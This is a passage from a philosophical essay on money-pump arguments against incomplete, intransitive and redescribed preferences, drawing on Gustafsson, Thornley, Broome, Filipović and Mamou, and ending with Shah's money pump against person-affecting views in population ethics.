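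Gustafsson would object that when the woman considers the second swap, the egg she gave up is a sunk cost. He discusses a similar response, in which she assumes that her earlier choice was rational and infers that she must now keep the album. He rejects it because he sees no reason why the rationality of a past choice should matter once the alternative is gone.

Agents who look ahead or keep to a plan generally raise this problem, but an agent with gaps in her preferences has an advantage over one with cyclic preferences. If the gambler with the dice planned to stop at B, she would have to turn down A− even though she preferred it. The woman with the album never has to act against a preference, because she uses her memory only to break a tie. If a coin toss can settle a choice between the album and A−, it's hard to see why her memory of the egg can't.

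Gustafsson could accept that the agent may break the tie in this way but deny that it must. If taking A− isn't irrational at that point, the agent's preferences still allow a loss, which is what his argument requires. Thornley needs only that the policy is available and that the agent loses nothing, by its own standards, by following it. An agent that follows the policy can't be exploited through its preferential gaps, whether or not rationality requires the policy.

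### What an agent can lose by refusing

An agent can avoid these pumps more simply by refusing every swap it doesn't prefer. John Wentworth described such an agent in the post *Why Subagents?* It preferred anchovy pizza to mushroom when it had anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it had mushroom, so it never traded one for the other. He saw nothing inherently wrong with this. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell retracted the claim and said that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that is worse for the agent than another it could have followed.

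Suppose there is also a pepperoni pizza, which the agent prefers to mushroom, and the agent has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. It starts with mushroom and could swap that for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. It refuses the first swap, so it keeps the mushroom pizza when it could certainly have had the pepperoni. This isn't a money pump, because the agent hasn't paid anyone. But like an agent that has paid for nothing, it has ended up with something it ranks below what it could have had.

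Wentworth and Lorell think that an agent in this position would gain by committing to some trades in advance. Suppose that half the time it starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time it starts with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If it refuses both swaps, it ends up with mushroom or anchovy, each half the time. If it commits to making both, it ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. The commitment replaces the chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. But an agent that always makes both swaps behaves as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps in its preferences.

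Thornley replied that the argument covers only one, short-sighted rule for choosing when preferences have gaps. An agent that knows it can later trade the anchovy for pepperoni will make at least the first swap. It then ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, neither of which is worse than anything it could have had. If the agent doesn't know about the pepperoni, it will miss out, but it won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

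The woman with the egg faces the same problem if the trader's second offer is to return the egg plus a dollar. The table shows her possible results under four ways of choosing when she knows both offers in advance.

| How she chooses | Second offer is the egg less $1 | Second offer is the egg plus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every swap her preferences allow | Egg less $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| Tosses a coin at each offer | Egg less $1 in a quarter of cases | Only the egg in half of cases |
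| Refuses every swap she doesn't prefer | Egg | Egg |
| Looks ahead and remembers | Egg or album | Album or egg plus $1 |

Only the last way of choosing never leaves her with something worse than she could have had.

A designer who chose the preferences of a short-sighted agent might still want to fill in its gaps, but whether that helps depends on which trades the agent is likely to meet. Thornley gives an example with two equally likely situations. In both, the agent first chooses between A and B. In one of them, choosing B would give it the chance to swap B for an improved A. In the other, choosing A would give it the chance to swap A for an improved B. It misses a certain improvement if it picks A in the first situation or B in the second. If it picks A with probability p, the chance of a miss is

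½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Making the agent always prefer A, or always prefer B, wouldn't reduce that chance at all. It would help if one situation were more likely than the other.

Looking ahead is also harder when the agent doesn't know whether the second offer will come. Suppose the woman thinks there is an even chance that, after she swaps the egg for the album, the trader will offer her the egg plus a dollar. If she swaps, she will end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar. Neither is worse than the egg, and the latter is better, so it may seem that she has to swap.

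But a general rule to that effect would cause worse problems. Suppose the rule required her to prefer one gamble to another whenever the first gave a better outcome in at least one event and a worse outcome in none, with gaps counting as "not worse". A trader could then offer her these lotteries on a roulette wheel with three equally likely colours.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Egg plus $1 | Album | Egg |
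| Lottery 2 | Egg | Egg plus $1 | Album |
| Lottery 3 | Album | Egg | Egg plus $1 |

She would have to prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 because of red, lottery 2 to lottery 3 because of blue, and lottery 3 to lottery 1 because of green. These preferences would form a strict cycle, although each lottery offers the same three prizes with the same chances. Gustafsson used the same pattern on the coffee drinker, but his dominance principle doesn't apply here, because when there is a preferential gap between two options, neither is at least as preferred as the other.

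A defender of gaps has good reason to reject the rule. Thornley compares a career in accountancy, the same career with an extra dollar of salary, and a career in music. If someone has no preference between accountancy and music, a small chance of the extra dollar need not give them one. The drawback is that an agent with gaps may sometimes pass up a swap that could have left it better off and couldn't have left it worse off.

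### Whether the gaps are still there

Critics of Thornley's policy suspect that it protects the agent by completing its preferences. Once the woman has given up the egg for the album and refused A−, she looks like someone who prefers the album to A−. More generally, an agent with a utility function may be able to make any single run of choices that the policy produces.

A single run of trades is weak evidence that an agent's preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. The first two swaps, taken separately, suggest that the agent is indifferent between A and B, but an indifferent agent would have taken the improved B. Thornley offers this as a pattern that the Caprice Rule allows and complete preferences don't. A critic can answer that an agent with complete preferences might prefer A to both versions of B and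 still swap it for B, knowing it could swap back, and this seems right for a single run.

The difference appears when the agent faces separate choices that don't form a pump. Suppose that when the woman is offered the egg or the album, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, even when one of them comes with a dollar. No fixed utility function fits all of these choices, because if the egg and the album had equal utilities, she would always take the one with the dollar. She could make the same choices by drawing one of Rabinowicz's two rankings at random before each new set of offers and following it throughout that set. Her preferences would then look complete within each set but not across sets.

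Gustafsson's account of preference supports this reading. He suggests that to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to rank the first above the second if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but has a method for working them out. The woman refuses A− because she remembers the egg, not because she ranks A− below the album. If she had never owned the egg, she might have taken A−.

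However, the gaps in the agent's preferences may matter less over time, because its policy rules out more later choices as it turns down more options. Thornley accepts that its preferences could become complete in effect once it has faced a wide enough range of options, though this might take very long or never happen. He also concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. If someone gave the woman a preference for the album over the egg, she would choose the album, and that choice would not conflict with her present preferences.

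Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems on this question and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps in an agent's preferences make it play strictly dominated strategies. A reader commented that the proposal only moves the problem earlier, because planning closes the gaps at the first step instead of gradually. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants the gaps to keep shaping what the agent does, but it doesn't show that the agent is exploitable. The agent can plan in advance what to do with the egg and the album without coming to prefer either.

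### When a gap breaks transitivity

All the gaps so far have been compatible with transitive strict preferences. If the candidate in the dean's office instead prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, his preferences are intransitive but contain no strict cycle.

The dean can offer to swap the candidate's A for C at no charge, then C for B at $20, then B for A at another $20. If the candidate is myopic and tosses a coin at the first offer, he loses $40 half the time, because he prefers to make both later swaps. That is twice the risk in the Single-Souring Money Pump, since only one step here depends on the coin. A candidate who looks ahead can see that if he accepts C, he will end up with A less $40. He prefers keeping A and the $40, so he refuses.

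The Upfront Money Pump doesn't reliably exploit him either, because it works only on an agent who expects to end up with B if he refuses to pay. The last offer is C in exchange for A. The candidate might refuse it and keep A, which he prefers to B, so he can't predict that he would end up with B. He may be better off paying nothing and waiting.

In his 2022 book, Gustafsson defends transitivity with an argument that assumes completeness. His argument for independence, another of the four axioms behind expected utility, assumes both completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three. If rational agents may have incomplete preferences, these arguments don't apply to them. Thornley relies on this when he denies that money pumps show that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility. But the case against strict cycles doesn't depend on completeness,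 since the agent has a preference between every two options in the cycle.

An apparent gap in an agent's preferences may instead be indeterminacy about what she prefers. In Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), someone compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and doesn't want to say that either is at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, or they may be complete but it is indeterminate which way they go. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if it permits only indeterminate ones and still requires completeness. Her hesitation fits either description, so we can't tell from it whether the argument applies to her.

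## When a payment is a loss and when two outcomes are the same

Every successful pump so far has left the agent with A− when it could have kept A. That is a loss only if the agent minds having A− instead of A. The trades form a circle only if the agent regards the A it gets back as the same thing it gave up. Both conditions depend on what the agent values, so a pattern of preferences isn't enough to build a pump.

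### What the trader can charge

If the trader had made all three swaps for free, the gambler with the dice would have gone from A to C to B and back to A, and lost nothing. Her cycle of preferences keeps her trading, but only the fee makes her poorer. So the trader needs a version of A that she likes less than A but still more than B. Gustafsson gets one from a principle he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference:

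if X ≻ Y, there is a souring X− of X such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y.

The idea is that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so they would still prefer X to Y if X came with a small enough loss. This soured version of X only has to be possible, which should ease any worry that a principle of rationality implies that something exists. But a trader who wants to make money from the gambler must be able to deliver it.

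Suppose the gambler doesn't care about money. Then die A with $20 less isn't a souring of die A. The trader gets richer, but by her own standards she has lost nothing. The trader can instead make her worse off in a way she does care about. If she likes her dice in good condition, he can give die A back with a scratch on it. He gains nothing from the scratch, but she is worse off by her own standards.

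An agent that never pays to swap is a harder case. Suppose the gambler always prefers more money, whichever die comes with it, and the dice matter to her only when the money is equal. She prefers C to A, but she would rather keep A than pay a cent for C. In the earlier proof's terms, the price w is zero for each of her three swaps. The total around the circuit is therefore also zero, and no trader can get any money out of her, even though her strict preferences form a cycle.

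He could still charge her in scratches if she would rather have a scratched A than an unmarked B. To be completely safe, she has to put everything else she cares about, including the condition of the dice, ahead of which die she has. Gustafsson's principle rules out such preferences as irrational, and he includes it to block the reply that the agent prefers not to pay for anything. But he supports it with the intuition about margins, which seems weaker for tie-breakers. Someone might prefer one of two free pens but be unwilling to give up a cent for it, and it's hard to see what mistake they have made. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, says that this assumption is not innocuous, because it implies a kind of continuity that people won't easily accept unless they already want preferences to be transitive and complete.

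### Things that don't come in small amounts

Some agents may care only about things that come in whole units, such as coins of the smallest denomination or the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. Imagine a boy who has the gambler's preferences among the dice and also collects marbles. He prefers A to B, but not enough to give up a whole marble, and half a marble is worth nothing to him. So even the smallest souring of A would stop him from trading B for it.

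Gustafsson replies by replacing the small loss with a small chance of a loss. On this version of the principle, if X ≻ Y, the agent also prefers to Y some lottery that gives X with probability p below 1 and a souring X− otherwise. The trader might offer the boy die A together with a 5% chance of having to hand over a marble. If the boy accepts, he takes a risk to get back a die he could have kept without risk, while the trader risks nothing. If the boy's preferences stay the same, the trader has about a 90% chance of getting at least one marble in 45 rounds. No number of rounds makes this certain, so it isn't quite the sure loss described in the exploitation claim.

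The reply also assumes something about the boy's attitude to risk, since the gambler who uses the dice only to break ties would refuse even a tiny chance of losing a cent. When no sure loss is small enough, the lottery principle requires much the same as the continuity axiom, which says (in part) that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y. Gustafsson's argument for that axiom assumes the other three axioms, so anyone who needs the lottery principle to argue against cycles would have to support it another way.

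The trader cannot exploit a gambler who cares only about which die she has, and not about money, scratches or her own time. A souring has to be worse in some respect she cares about, so he cannot leave her with a soured version of the same die. He can stop trading when she has die B, which she ranks below A, but then she has exchanged one die for another, not ended up with a soured version of the one she had. She would have had the same complaint about A, because she prefers C to it.

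Taken literally, Unidimensional Continuity implies that this gambler is irrational because she cares about too few things, which is hard to believe. But she is an unusual agent. If she cared even slightly about one other thing that someone could make a little worse, and would give up a little of it for a better die, the trader could start exploiting her again.

### Coming back to a different place

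*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay critical of Gustafsson's book, describes someone who keeps paying to move from city to city in a circle. Say there are three cities and each trip costs a dollar. After three trips she is back in the first city and $3 poorer. If she wanted only to be in a better city, she has paid $3 for nothing. But if she enjoys travelling, she has bought three journeys. She would accept the same trades at the same prices in either case.

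The trader could find out which it is by offering her a choice between paying $3 to go round and paying $2 to stay put. If she cares only about where she ends up and how much money she has, she will think staying put is the better of two bad deals. If she likes travelling, she will think staying put means paying $2 for nothing.

The essay grants that a trader who knew exactly what the agent wanted might build a money pump from those preferences instead. For example, if her preferences among journeys were cyclic, he could charge her for each swap of one journey for another, but he would have to know that she cared about journeys. The essay adds that the agent decides what a series of offers amounts to, and that a trader who could decide this for her would already control part of her mind.

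An agent may also care about what it could have had. Gustafsson discusses Frederic Schick's objection that someone might prefer A− to B but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". In the dice game, such a gambler would take the first two swaps, remember that she had die A for free, and refuse to buy it back. Unlike the woman with the Fabergé egg, who could use her memory only to break a tie, this gambler strictly prefers to stop at B, so she isn't acting against her preferences by refusing.

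### If every difference counts

If agents may count any difference between outcomes, this kind of defence works for everyone. Suppose refusing any swap ends the trading, so that the gambler who accepts all three has four possible endings. We can include the route in the description of each ending, and subtract one point from the value of any ending whose route differs from what she actually does.

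| Result and route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Die A, after refusing C | −1 |
| Die C, after accepting C and refusing B | −1 |
| Die B, after accepting C and B and refusing to buy A back | −1 |
| Die A less the fee, after accepting everything | 0 |

These numbers are a utility function, so the preferences they represent have no cycles and no gaps. She maximises her utility by accepting each offer, because accepting leads to 0 and refusing leads to −1. The trader has her money, but she ends up with what is now her favourite result, "Die A less the fee, after accepting everything".

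The construction works for any agent and any finite series of offers. We write down what the agent would do at each point, describe each outcome by the whole route that led to it, and rank outcomes with fewer departures from the agent's behaviour higher. A choice adds a departure exactly when it differs from what the agent would do, so the agent's own behaviour always ranks best. If we may describe outcomes like this, every series of choices is consistent and no agent is ever exploited.

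These preferences explain nothing, since we had to know what the gambler would do before we could write them down. Gustafsson concludes that a theory of rationality needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same. Without one, we can explain away any apparent violation of the theory's requirements by describing the outcomes more finely.

### Home, Rome and the mountains

The rule can't simply forbid finer descriptions, because some of them are sensible. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Turning them down for Rome seems cultured, not cowardly. So his preferences form a cycle:

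home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

He can remove the cycle by splitting "home" in two. Let Hr be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hm be staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are now

Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm,

which is an ordinary ranking.

The same method works for people with much worse reasons. Filipović invents an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we count buying Fiat in these two cases as different outcomes, his preferences are as consistent as Maurice's.

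The split also removes most of what transitivity required of Maurice. His four outcomes make six pairs, but only three of them are choices he could face between two holidays: Hr and R, R and M, and M and Hm. He can't choose between Hr and M, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering is Hm. For similar reasons, he can't choose between R and Hm, or between Hr and Hm. Given his preferences over the first three pairs, transitivity determines his preferences only over the other three, so it no longer rules out any choice he could make between two holidays.

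Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find the same emptiness in an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so she takes the small slice when the choice is between small and medium, but the medium slice when there is also a large one. This breaks the rule that someone who chooses an option from a set should still choose it when other options are removed. Her choices no longer break the rule if each slice is described together with what it leaves for other people, but only because the two sets then have no options in common and the rule doesn't apply.

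James Dreier tried to make transitivity a substantive requirement by asking about choices Maurice could never actually be offered. As Filipović explains, Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and compare that with mountaineering. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive after all. This is a real test, because Maurice could fail it. But Filipović points out that Herb can pass it, as he may well prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen. His preferences would then be consistent, although they seem just as odd as before.

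In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects that a sensible person can also fail Dreier's test. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but she likes skiing, and she avoids Rome only when she could have stayed at home, because Rome then makes her homesick. She has no reason to prefer Hr to skiing. But it seems to be mere accident that the test is about home, when Rome is the outcome she would split in two. Mamou grants that Dreier could test all such comparisons, but thinks it implausible that people must work through so many imaginary choices to count as rational.

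### Who decides which differences count

Under Broome's own limit, two outcomes count as different if they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one of them, and otherwise they count as the same. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice is one, on his view, because it makes staying at home a worse outcome. His alternative rule lets people distinguish outcomes however they like but requires them to be indifferent between them unless there is a justifier. Under either rule, if being on offer beside Volkswagen doesn't make Fiat shares any worse, Herb's preferences are intransitive again.

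Any such limit needs a way to tell which differences are justifiers. In Filipović's version of Maurice's story, if Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for refusing to go there. If feeling silly is a justifier, it's unclear why Herb's hatred isn't. If it isn't one, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him. What counts as cowardly also varies from place to place, so one person might be rational and another not, even though they have the same preferences and reasons.

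Under Gustafsson's slightly different rule, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The two rules give different results if some outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap, in which the agent neither prefers one outcome to the other nor is indifferent between them. Broome's rule would count these outcomes as the same because nobody could rationally prefer one to the other, which seems wrong when they are so different.

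His rule faces a puzzle if rationality requires people to be indifferent between two cups of coffee when they can't taste the difference. Suppose a drinker can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. Then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't.

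Under this rule, Schick's gambler can't defend herself by preferring B to "A− when I could have kept A". By the time she decides whether to buy die A back, she can no longer have it for free, whatever she does. Gustafsson regards this loss as a sunk cost, and thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has been money pumped. But he adds that paying for something needn't be irrational once you can no longer have it for free.

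Gustafsson is more lenient towards a mother in an example from Mark Machina. She has one treat and two children, and would be equally happy for either to get it, but she prefers to decide by tossing a coin. Once the coin has favoured Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson accepts this preference if it is rational to care about fairness, because a child getting a treat fairly is then a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. But the coin toss is as much in the past as the gambler's lost chance to keep her die. If fairness can make outcomes different but having been cheated can't, that must be because only fairness is worth caring about. He acknowledges in passing that a restriction like this departs from a purely formal decision theory.

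Mamou defends a view that avoids such judgements and goes back to David Hume. On this view, a preference can be irrational only in combination with other preferences or with a false belief. On Mamou's account, decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook that describes bets on the colour of a ball by their payoffs alone assumes that the bettor doesn't care about the colours. Maurice may say that his three original outcomes include everything that matters to him, or that the four do, but not both. His preferences are irrational if he says three, but not if he says four. Mamou thinks a separate theory should determine which description is right.

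Some arithmetic supports this account of Maurice. Suppose Hr, R, M and Hm are worth $3, $2, $1 and nothing to him. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou discusses, the value of plain "home" is an average of Hr and Hm, weighted by how likely each is. If c is the probability that staying at home will be cowardly, that average is

3(1 − c) + 0c = 3 − 3c.

He prefers home to Rome only if this is more than 2, so c must be below 1/3. He prefers mountaineering to home only if it is less than 1, so c must be above 2/3. No value of c fits both answers, so he must have understood "home" differently each time.

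### What consistency protects Maurice from

The cost of letting agents describe their own outcomes is that a trader may not care about their descriptions. He deals in trips and tickets. Filipović shows that Maurice can lose money to him even after the split has made his preferences transitive. With the values above, and a price of 50 cents for each swap, it goes like this:

| What happens | Value to Maurice of what he has | He pays |
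|---|---|---|
| He swaps mountaineering for Rome | Rises from $1 to $2 | 50 cents |
| He swaps Rome for home | Rises from $2 to $3 | 50 cents |
| The trader offers him mountaineering | Falls from $3 to nothing | Nothing |
| He swaps home for mountaineering | Rises from nothing to $1 | 50 cents |

He is going mountaineering again and is $1.50 poorer. The earlier proof that an agent with a utility function can't lose money on a circuit doesn't apply, because it assumes that what the agent gets in one trade is what he gives up in the next. Here the trader's offer turns Hr into Hm between two trades.

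Broome thinks this is no evidence of irrationality. In his view the trader is like someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him, and being rational can't protect anyone from that. Filipović replies that the trader has no secret knowledge or other unfair advantage. If money pumps are supposed to show why people should have transitive preferences, transitive preferences should protect them from this kind of trading. He had already argued in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023) that defenders of the Humean view must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up money pumps as an effective argument for the axioms.

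Whether consistency protects Maurice depends on whether he knows the offers in advance. If he does, he can see that going home will bring the offer of mountaineering, so he stops at Rome. Rome is worth $2 to him and has cost him 50 cents, so he ends up better off than he started. More generally, an agent will get the best result available if it ranks every result consistently, counting the route as part of the result, and correctly predicts its own choices.

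Filipović's objection seems right for a Maurice who considers each offer as it comes. Another Maurice might fail Dreier's test because he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home even if staying at home weren't cowardly. Both make the same choice between any two holidays, so the trader can take as much from one as from the other. The pump therefore can't show what is wrong with failing the test.

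Filipović would rather describe outcomes as goods that people can choose and exchange whatever the alternatives are. By that standard, $100 stolen and $100 received as a gift can still be different outcomes, but Hr and Hm can't. Maurice's preferences are then cyclic, and a trader can exploit him if Maurice always takes what he prefers. Filipović thinks transitivity may not be required in every situation, so he doesn't conclude that Maurice is irrational. He also thinks Maurice could avoid being exploited by choosing the first holiday he finds acceptable.

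### Whether the claim is still about structure

None of these rules yields a claim about the structure of preferences alone. If there is no limit on how finely we describe outcomes, the claim applies to no agent. If there is a limit, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count before we can say whether an agent's preferences form a cycle, and that decision concerns what the agent values. Mamou only has to find out what those values are, while Broome and Gustafsson also have to judge whether they are reasonable.

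Mamou's rule seems the best of the three for deciding whether someone can exploit an agent, because a money pump is supposed to leave the agent worse off by its own standards. If the traveller really enjoys her trips, she hasn't lost $3 for nothing, even if a philosopher could show that she ought not to enjoy them. Showing that would count against her rationality, which is a separate question. The rule also doesn't let her explain away a loss by inventing a preference afterwards, because what she cares about is a fact about her. One way to find out what she cares about is the trader's offer to let her stay put for $2.

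A narrower claim is still true. Suppose an agent has a strict preference cycle among outcomes described in all the detail it cares about. Suppose also that a trader can offer those outcomes without changing them, and that the agent would give up a little of something else for each swap. If the agent judges each offer on its own, the money pump works the same way whether the outcomes are dice, jobs or journeys. But an observer who knows only which trades an agent accepted can't tell whether it meets these conditions.

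## The same trades offered to different views about creating people

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about who should exist and how many people there should be. It provides a case where a trader can make the same offers to people with different values. Jan Narveson summed up one popular view in a 1973 slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call such views person-affecting. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* defines them as views on which, other things being equal, we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to. Part of their appeal is that declining to create someone leaves no existing person worse off.

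In *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Rohin Shah describes three worlds that differ only in what happens to Alice. She never exists in world N, will exist and be slightly happy in S, and will exist and be very happy in V. Someone who agrees with the slogan starts in N and accepts three trades.

| Trade | From | To | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | N | S | He receives $0.01 |
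| Improvement | S | V | He pays $1.00 |
| Prevention | V | N | He receives $0.01 |

He is back in N and has lost 98 cents. (Shah explains in the comments that the prevention trade stops Alice from coming into existence and doesn't kill anyone.)

His preferences are V ≻ S, S ∼ N and N ∼ V, the same pattern as the coffee drinker who cared only about taste. The two cents are the bonuses that get this man to accept the trades between options he is indifferent between.

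The bonuses work only if "neutral" means indifferent. If he has a preferential gap between N and each of the other worlds, he is in the same position as the woman with the egg and the album. He need not be willing to create Alice, or to prevent her creation, for an extra cent, and he could protect himself by remembering what he has turned down. Thornley's definition, on which we may create happy people but don't have to, fits either reading.

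### Counting new people at a discount

Shah also considers someone who thinks that creating happy people is worth a tenth as much as giving the same happiness to people who will exist anyway. Suppose a very happy life is worth 2 units of utility before the discount. This person will create Alice for nothing, give up 1 unit to improve her life, and then accept half a unit to prevent her existence, because they count preventing it as a loss of only 0.2. The three trades leave them half a unit worse off.

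The same reasoning works for other discounts. Let s and v be the full values of the slightly happy and very happy lives, and let d be the weight he gives to creating or preventing a life. The most he would pay for all three trades together is

ds + (v − s) − dv = (1 − d)(v − s).

If d is a tenth, v is 2 and s is a half, that comes to 1.35 units. The total shrinks as d rises and reaches zero only when d is 1, which means he cares as much about creating happiness as about improving lives. If d is more than 1, the trader can profit by running the trades in the opposite direction.

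The formula assumes that he gives the same weight to creating a life as to preventing one. A commenter had understood person-affecting views differently, as neutral about adding a happy person but opposed to going from a happy person to no one. Shah agrees that nobody could money-pump a man who counted going from Alice to no one as a loss of all her welfare. Such a man never pays more for a swap than it adds to Alice's welfare (counting N as zero), so the proof about circuits applies to him.

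Shah objects that this man's decisions depend on what he takes as the starting point. Reducing the risk of human extinction matters enormously to him if he thinks of it as keeping a future full of happy people, but not at all if he thinks of it as adding happy people to an empty future. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants guidance from the view, but it doesn't make the man exploitable.

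### Four families of views

Elliott Thornley replied under the post that each main family of person-affecting views in philosophy seems to avoid the pump.

| View | What matters | What someone who holds it does |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | The welfare of people who exist now | Refuses the improvement trade |
| Actualism | The welfare of everyone who will actually exist | May refuse the prevention trade |
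| Necessitarianism | The welfare of people who will exist whatever he chooses | Refuses the improvement trade |
| Harm-minimisation | How far people fall short of the welfare they could have had | Refuses the creation trade |

A presentist won't pay a dollar for Alice's sake because she doesn't exist yet. He is indifferent between all three worlds apart from the money, so he would accept a cent to create her and another to prevent her for as long as the trader kept paying.

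A necessitarian also keeps his dollar if he considers all his choices together, because whether Alice exists depends on what he does. A myopic necessitarian considers each trade separately. Alice exists in both worlds of the improvement trade, so he pays the dollar. He then takes the cent in the prevention trade, because she exists in only one of its two worlds. He loses 98 cents, like the man in Shah's example.

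An actualist can justify refusing to prevent Alice's existence, because if he refuses, she will exist and her happiness will count. He can also justify accepting, because then she won't exist, her happiness won't count, and he will be a cent richer. Either answer seems right once he has given it, so his view permits the loss but doesn't require it. It is easy to sympathise with Shah's remark that he doesn't understand how actualists make decisions.

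The commenter MichaelStJules pointed out that some of these answers depend on when the trader makes the offers. Suppose the trader waits until after Alice's birth to offer the improvement. She now exists whatever anyone chooses, so the presentist and the necessitarian both pay the dollar. They then refuse the prevention trade, which by this time would mean killing her or somehow making it true that she was never born. They end up in V, 99 cents poorer. This isn't a money pump, because they got a very happy Alice for the money. But before her birth they would have ranked this result below N, so if they foresee the improvement trade, they should refuse to create her.

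Ben Millwood thought it unreasonable for an ethical view to reach a new verdict just because time has passed. If a presentist knew that Alice's mother was in labour, he might have to ring the hospital to find out whether the improvement was worth a dollar. Millwood also disliked the idea of refusing to create Alice just to stop oneself from making a choice that would later seem best. MichaelStJules replied that in this example only presentists face the problem of verdicts changing with time. A necessitarian might face a similar problem before conception, when it isn't settled which child there will be, but he at least learns something when that is settled.

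Thornley concluded that Shah's argument gives people who like the slogan a reason to adopt a different person-affecting view, but that they would need other arguments to give up such views altogether. Shah said he hadn't been trying to make them give up such views. He thought the slogan was closer to what most people believe, and reported that someone new to population ethics had found the other views ridiculous (he left out actualism). One person's reaction is weak evidence, but Shah may well be right about the slogan's appeal.

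The presentist hears the same offers as the man in Shah's example but keeps his money because he values different things. His values protect him by giving him different preferences, since he has no strict preference for V over S. So if the claim that exploitation doesn't depend on values covers only agents with a particular pattern of preferences, he isn't a counterexample to it. The myopic necessitarian has that pattern and loses his money.

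### When the ranking depends on the menu

The harm-minimiser won't create a slightly happy Alice because she could have been very happy. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops such a view. A person's peak is her highest welfare in any available outcome, counting non-existence as zero. An outcome's harm is the total amount by which the people who exist in it fall below their peaks. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

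Meacham applies this to three worlds just like Shah's, where the slightly happy life has a welfare of 5 and the very happy one has a welfare of 10.

| Available worlds | Harm in N | Harm in S | Harm in V | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and S | 0 | 0 | – | Both |
| S and V | – | 5 | 0 | V |
| N and V | 0 | – | 0 | Both |
| N, S and V | 0 | 5 | 0 | N and V |

The first three rows match the preferences of the man in Shah's example. If a harm-minimiser treats the options in each offer as the only ones he will have, he will make all three trades and lose 98 cents. If he knows that V will be available, he avoids this loss because, by the last row, he refuses to create Alice in S. The trader could hide V until later, but would then be relying on information that the harm-minimiser lacks.

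The view violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on what else is available. N and S are equally acceptable until V becomes available. In the discussion under Shah's post, Lukas Gloor accepts this consequence and gives an example in its favour. A selfish millionaire takes $1,000 to have a child who will grow up with only the means of a household in the poorest tenth. That seems wrong if he could have given a child much more, but having a child with the same means seems fine for a family that is that poor and gives its child everything it can.

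MichaelStJules gives an example in which someone's preferences between pairs of options form a strict cycle. The person prefers having a child and being a so-so parent to having no child, because it is better for him and no worse for the child. He prefers being a devoted parent to being a so-so one, because the child gains so much. But he prefers having no child to being a devoted parent, because devotion is so much trouble and, without a child, nobody exists who could complain. With all three options available, he would have no child. MichaelStJules finds the approach in Thomas (2019), *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, most promising. As MichaelStJules describes it, the approach compares the options in pairs and then uses a voting method to choose among those available, which avoids a cycle within any one set of options.

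Menu-dependent views also have problems. In one of Meacham's cases, the options are to create nobody, to create two people with welfare 5 and 10, or to create the same two people with welfare 6 and 9. Creating the people under either option harms one of them by one unit, because that person would have been better off under the other, so his view requires creating nobody. Yet if only one of those two options were available alongside creating nobody, his view would permit it. Thornley thinks parents expecting twins arguably face a choice like this, because however they divide their time and money, a different division would have been better for one of the twins.

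He compares a related problem to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Meacham replies that the verdict about the two pairs seems odd only because we slip back into assuming independence, which he thinks we have good reason to reject. These problems may be a reason to reject the view, but they don't give a trader a way to make money from someone who knows all the options.

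### Trades that might be impossible

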